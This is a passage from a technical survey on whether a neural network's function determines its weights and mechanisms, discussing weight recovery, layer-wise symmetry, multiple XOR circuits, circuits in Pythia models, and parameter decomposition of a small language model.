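The largest deep teacher was the network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, trained on MNIST. From 50 students with layers of 90 neurons, the method recovered the correct width for the first two hidden layers and found 34 neurons in the third. Similar-sized networks trained from a random start had about a thousand times the error of the recovered network. On a shallow MNIST teacher, Martinelli and colleagues also tried three pruning methods, which remove weights or neurons from a trained network. None reached both a low error and the teacher's size.

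The teacher's training data may not be necessary. When the researchers queried an MNIST teacher with FashionMNIST images, they recovered 71 neurons for a teacher with 64, with an average angle of 1.2°. They expect some kinds of images to work less well, and they leave open how many queries the method needs. The main limitation is that training larger networks to a sufficiently low loss takes too much computation, which has kept the experiments small.

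## What recovered weights do and do not explain

Suppose a network's function determines its weights up to trivial symmetries. It may seem to follow that there is only one correct explanation of how the network works. The argument has two premises:

1. A network's behaviour fixes its weights.
2. Its weights fix its mechanism.

Its behaviour would then fix its mechanism, and any two people who explained the network correctly would have to agree.

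The conclusion follows only if "behaviour" and "mechanism" keep the same meaning throughout. In the theorems, "behaviour" means exact outputs on a whole region of inputs, but people usually want to explain how a network performs one task on inputs that occur in practice. "Mechanism" can mean every operation the weights carry out, in which case the weights determine it by definition. More often it means a shorter description that a person can follow, and one set of weights may have several such descriptions.

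### A symmetry that appears in every layer

In at least one case, identifiability implies a fact about a network's internals. Shahverdi and colleagues study networks whose function is equivariant, which means that transforming the input in a certain way, such as mirroring an image, always transforms the output in a matching way or leaves it unchanged. They prove that if such a network is identifiable, every layer is equivariant too, so each transformation of the input corresponds to a fixed transformation of every hidden layer's activations. In a tanh network, that transformation can only reorder the neurons and flip their signs.

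A small example is

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·tanh(2x₁ + x₂) + 3·tanh(x₁ + 2x₂),

which has the same value if x₁ and x₂ trade places. At (1, 0) the two neurons' totals are 2 and 1, and at (0, 1) they are 1 and 2. Swapping the inputs therefore swaps the neurons, and the output layer ignores the swap because it gives both neurons the same weight.

We could have predicted the second neuron from the first and the network's symmetry. Suppose an irreducible tanh network has two hidden neurons, swapping its inputs never changes its output, and one neuron has the weight row (2, 1), no bias and an outgoing weight of 3. As in the earlier argument about mirrored images, swapping the two entries in every row must give the same neurons up to order and sign. The other neuron must therefore have no bias and either the row (1, 2) with an outgoing weight of 3 or the row (-1, -2) with an outgoing weight of -3.

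The same reasoning shows that no neuron in such a network can have the row (1, −1) and no bias. Swapping the inputs would flip its sign, so its outgoing weight would have to equal its own negative and therefore be zero.

The general proof extends this argument to every layer. For each transformation g, it builds a second network by applying g within the first layer's weights and undoing its effect in the last layer's. Both networks compute the same function because the original is equivariant. Identifiability then implies that exactly one choice of trivial symmetry for each hidden layer turns one network into the other. Because this choice is unique, the symmetries for two transformations combine in the same way as the transformations themselves, so they form a consistent action on each layer.

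Redundant neurons can keep a network's weights from sharing the symmetry of the function it computes. In an example by Shahverdi and colleagues, with activation σ, the network −2·σ(x₁ + x₂) + 0·σ(2x₁ + 3x₂) is symmetric in its inputs, but the inactive neuron has weight row (2, 3) and there is no matching neuron with row (3, 2). Setting the inactive neuron's row to zero restores the symmetry of the weights without changing the function. Their theorem therefore also covers networks that consist of a smaller identifiable network plus suitable copies and inactive neurons.

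In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) proved that if a two-layer ReLU network with invertible weight matrices is equivariant, its hidden layer is too. They conjectured that image networks trained to respect a symmetry are nearly equivariant in every layer. In support, they found a lower loss barrier between a ResNet50 image classifier and its own mirror image than between two separately trained ResNet50s.

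The result does not hold for ReLU networks in general. The three-neuron function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) from the section on one hidden layer has the same value at x and −x for every input x. Its hidden activations are as follows.

| Input | Hidden activations | Negated input | Hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |

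The two inputs in the left column give the same activations, but their negatives give different activations from each other. So no rule that acts on the hidden activations alone can reproduce the effect of negating the input, even though the output respects the negation exactly. The hidden symmetry that flips all three neurons makes this possible.

In their CIFAR10 experiment, Shahverdi and colleagues trained the tanh classifier to ignore left-right mirroring but not up-down mirroring, which served as a control. The error in predicting the first layer's response was 0.077 for left-right mirroring and 0.48 for up-down mirroring. In a separate network with eight attention heads, two heads exchanged attention patterns when the researchers mirrored the image.

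This knowledge about the inside of a network follows from the network's function, but it covers only how the parts correspond to one another, not what any of them is for. For example, knowing that (2, 1) must have a partner (1, 2) does not explain why the network computes 2x₁ + x₂.

### Several circuits in one set of weights

The step from weights to mechanism is harder to defend when the explanation has to be short. Consider a network with four ReLU neurons:

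f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1) + ReLU(2x − 2y − 1) + ReLU(3y − 3x − 2).

The network has no twins and no zero-sum group, so by Stock and Gribonval's theorem its function determines its weights up to permutation and positive rescaling. If each input is 0 or 1 and we read an output above ½ as "true", the network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is 1.

| Input | Neurons 1 and 2 only | Neurons 3 and 4 only | Whole network |
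|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair gives the right answer when we switch off the other, so there are two circuits for XOR with no neuron in common. Each circuit may also have more than one interpretation. Neuron 1 outputs 0, 1 or 2. We can describe it as detecting whether at least one input is 1, with neuron 2 cancelling its output when both are 1, or equally as counting the ones, with neuron 2 correcting the count when it reaches two.

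*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests two strategies for explaining a network and shows how common such ambiguity is in small trained networks. The first strategy finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets it, for instance by assigning a logic gate to each neuron. The second starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for parts of the network that match its intermediate steps. A match must be causal, meaning that changing the activations in that part changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

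For a network trained on XOR, the first strategy found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second found 159 ways to map algorithms onto the network. Larger networks had more explanations, and training a network on several tasks reduced the number. Explanations were also not unique in a case based on MNIST digits.

Counts like these may exaggerate the disagreement between explanations. In the four-neuron example, six of the 16 subsets of neurons compute XOR, but four of those just add unnecessary neurons to one of the two pairs. The two pairs still use different methods, since at the input (½, 0), neurons 1 and 2 output ½ while neurons 3 and 4 output 0.

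The weights show that the network contains both pairs and adds their outputs. The ambiguity arises when someone asks for a smaller part that is sufficient for four particular inputs. The second premise therefore holds for a complete account of the computation, but choosing a shorter one requires a further criterion. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses two responses. One is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that helps to predict or control the network. The other, for those who think real understanding requires uniqueness, is to adopt stricter criteria.

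### Different circuits in language models

Two circuits that look different may still be versions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. An automated method then removed the connections that mattered least, leaving a circuit. Three runs for each condition and model gave 75 circuits.

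The circuits differed between bands, and even between runs on the same band. However, connections found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the method picks one circuit from a set of interchangeable ones. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules. In the six models where the rules relied on different parts, the tests distinguished them.

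This weakens the objection from multiple circuits, but only at the level of connections between whole attention heads and layers. Two computations that differ inside a head could look the same at that level. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also gives contrary evidence, reporting that the circuits it compared functionally were not interchangeable, although it accepts that explanations need not be unique. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two circuits are variants of one mechanism.

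Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied individual neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using questions that required two steps. In one, the intermediate answer was Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*, and the final answer was Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question that asked only for the intermediate answer. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

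Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the cut-off between these groups of cases after seeing some of the results. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the scores of the two answers and did not check them by having the models generate text.

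Yavuz found that the neurons' effects mostly add up, so these subsets may be different ways to push the score past the same threshold rather than separate mechanisms. The result still shows that "these 12 neurons produce the answer" is too strong a conclusion to draw from an experiment that changes all 12 at once.

### Dividing known weights into modules

Parameter decomposition is meant to supply the missing criteria. It decomposes the network's weights, rather than its neurons, into modules, because a computation may be spread over many neurons that also take part in other computations. Each module is a full set of weights for the network, usually with most of them near zero, and the modules must sum to the original weights.

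Requiring only that the modules sum to the network's weights leaves them almost entirely undetermined, since any matrix can move from one module to another without changing the sum. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds two more requirements. As few modules as possible should be enough to reproduce the network's output on each input, and each module should be simple, as measured by the rank of its matrices. The paper calls the requirement about the sum "faithfulness", which is stricter than reproducing the network's behaviour.

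A layer that simply copies two inputs shows how the criteria work. Its weight matrix is the identity, which we can split in at least two ways:

[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = ½·[[1, 1], [1, 1]] + ½·[[1, −1], [−1, 1]].

All four modules have rank one. If only one input is non-zero at a time, the first split is better because each input uses just one module, while the second split always uses both. If the inputs are always equal or opposite, the second split is better. The weights are identical in both cases, so the choice of modules depends on the data as well as the weights.

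Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy models whose parts they knew. In one, a network stores five input features in two hidden dimensions, and each column of its weight matrix handles one feature. The recovered modules closely matched the columns' directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. In a larger model with 40 features and ten hidden dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the modules were about 7% too short.

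In another test, a network with 50 neurons approximated 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input feature. The method found a module for each function, although several functions shared each neuron. Some modules also contained part of a second function. This happened more often when the researchers split the 50 neurons between two layers.

These results show that training can find modules that satisfy the criteria. They are weaker evidence that the criteria identify a network's true mechanisms, since Braun and colleagues regard the columns in the first toy model as its mechanisms precisely because the columns are faithful, minimal and simple. They also often had to adjust the training settings extensively to get the right answer, which is harder when the answer is unknown. Their measure of simplicity, rank, is defined layer by layer, so the same computation may count as more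 complex when a network spreads it over two layers.

### Do the criteria give a single answer?

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample showing that the criteria need strengthening. For every training example, one can invent a simple module that reproduces the network's output on that example alone, then add one more module to make the sum correct. Each example then needs only one module, but the decomposition is a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works.

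Their remedy is to require that the output stay the same when any combination of unneeded modules is removed, fully or partially. The lookup table fails this test because leaving some of the other examples' modules in place would change the output. A 2025 method called stochastic parameter decomposition tests random combinations of removals. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the combinations that change the output most. To keep the computation manageable, it divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which can later be grouped into modules.

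Bushnaq and colleagues applied this decomposition method to a language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Keeping only the pieces that mattered raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also falls short of the requirement that removing supposedly unneeded pieces should barely change the output. A 20-step search for harmful removals found some that changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.83, and a 320-step search found some that changed it by 40.

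A direct test of uniqueness is to repeat the decomposition from a different random start. Each rank-one piece is the product of two vectors. For the best matches between two runs, these vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.48 and 0.52, compared with about 0.13 before training. The similarity between whole pieces was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The 0.28 makes the match look worse than it is, because the similarity of two rank-one pieces is the product of their vectors' similarities. Even so, the two runs clearly produced different sets of pieces.

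The disagreement could arise because training stops short of the best decomposition, or because several decompositions satisfy the criteria equally well. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a whole space of optimal decompositions. They also say that they lack a principled measure of a piece's simplicity, and that low rank and infrequent use are only proxies for it.

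Agreement between runs would not show how a layer's weights compute its output either. Transcoders, which approximate a layer with many simple functions, only a few of which are active at once, reached a similarity of 0.81 between runs with their usual training. But their descriptions have a different mathematical form from the layer they replace, so they can be consistent without explaining its weights.

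### From behaviour to weights in a language model

The premise that behaviour fixes the weights faces a different set of problems in language models. A model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, whereas most of the uniqueness theorems assume inputs that vary continuously. The XOR example shows why this matters. On the four inputs made of zeros and ones, the networks

ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1) and ReLU(2x − 2y − 1) + ReLU(3y − 3x − 2)

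have identical outputs. Each is identifiable when the inputs can be any real numbers, but someone who can enter only zeros and ones can never tell them apart.

The finite-sample results for analytic networks from the previous section help only partly. They hold for almost every large enough set of inputs, but token vectors are not chosen at random and could form one of the exceptional sets. For softmax attention, those results also determine the function but not the weights.

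Token vectors create another ambiguity, because the model learns them along with its other weights. In a plain network, multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix and the first layer's weights by its inverse leaves every output unchanged. An observer who sees only tokens and outputs therefore can't recover the first layer's weight rows, even up to order and scale.

Observed behaviour usually covers only a small share of the possible sequences. In another experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a 0.6-billion-parameter model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations barely varied between questions. The model's answers to these questions therefore provide very little information about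 how the neurons' incoming weights respond to the input.

Limited data can also undermine the conclusion that every layer is symmetric. Bökman and Kahl describe images in which an important feature always appears in both its normal and its mirrored form. A network that recognises only the normal form gives the same answer for each image and its mirror image, so it is symmetric on the data. But its layers need not be symmetric, and it would miss the feature in an image that contained only the mirrored form.

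Whether weights can be identified also depends on the architecture. The 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has softmax attention, GELU activations, normalisation and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Shahverdi and colleagues leave normalisation and skip connections out of their attention model, and even then, identifiability for deep softmax attention remains open. GELU also lets pairs of neurons pass a signal through unchanged. Skip connections let a signal bypass a layer, so if a layer contributes nothing, the network effectively has one layer fewer. The 2026 result on polynomial residual networks shows that skip connections do not always prevent identifiability, but it relies on polynomial activations.
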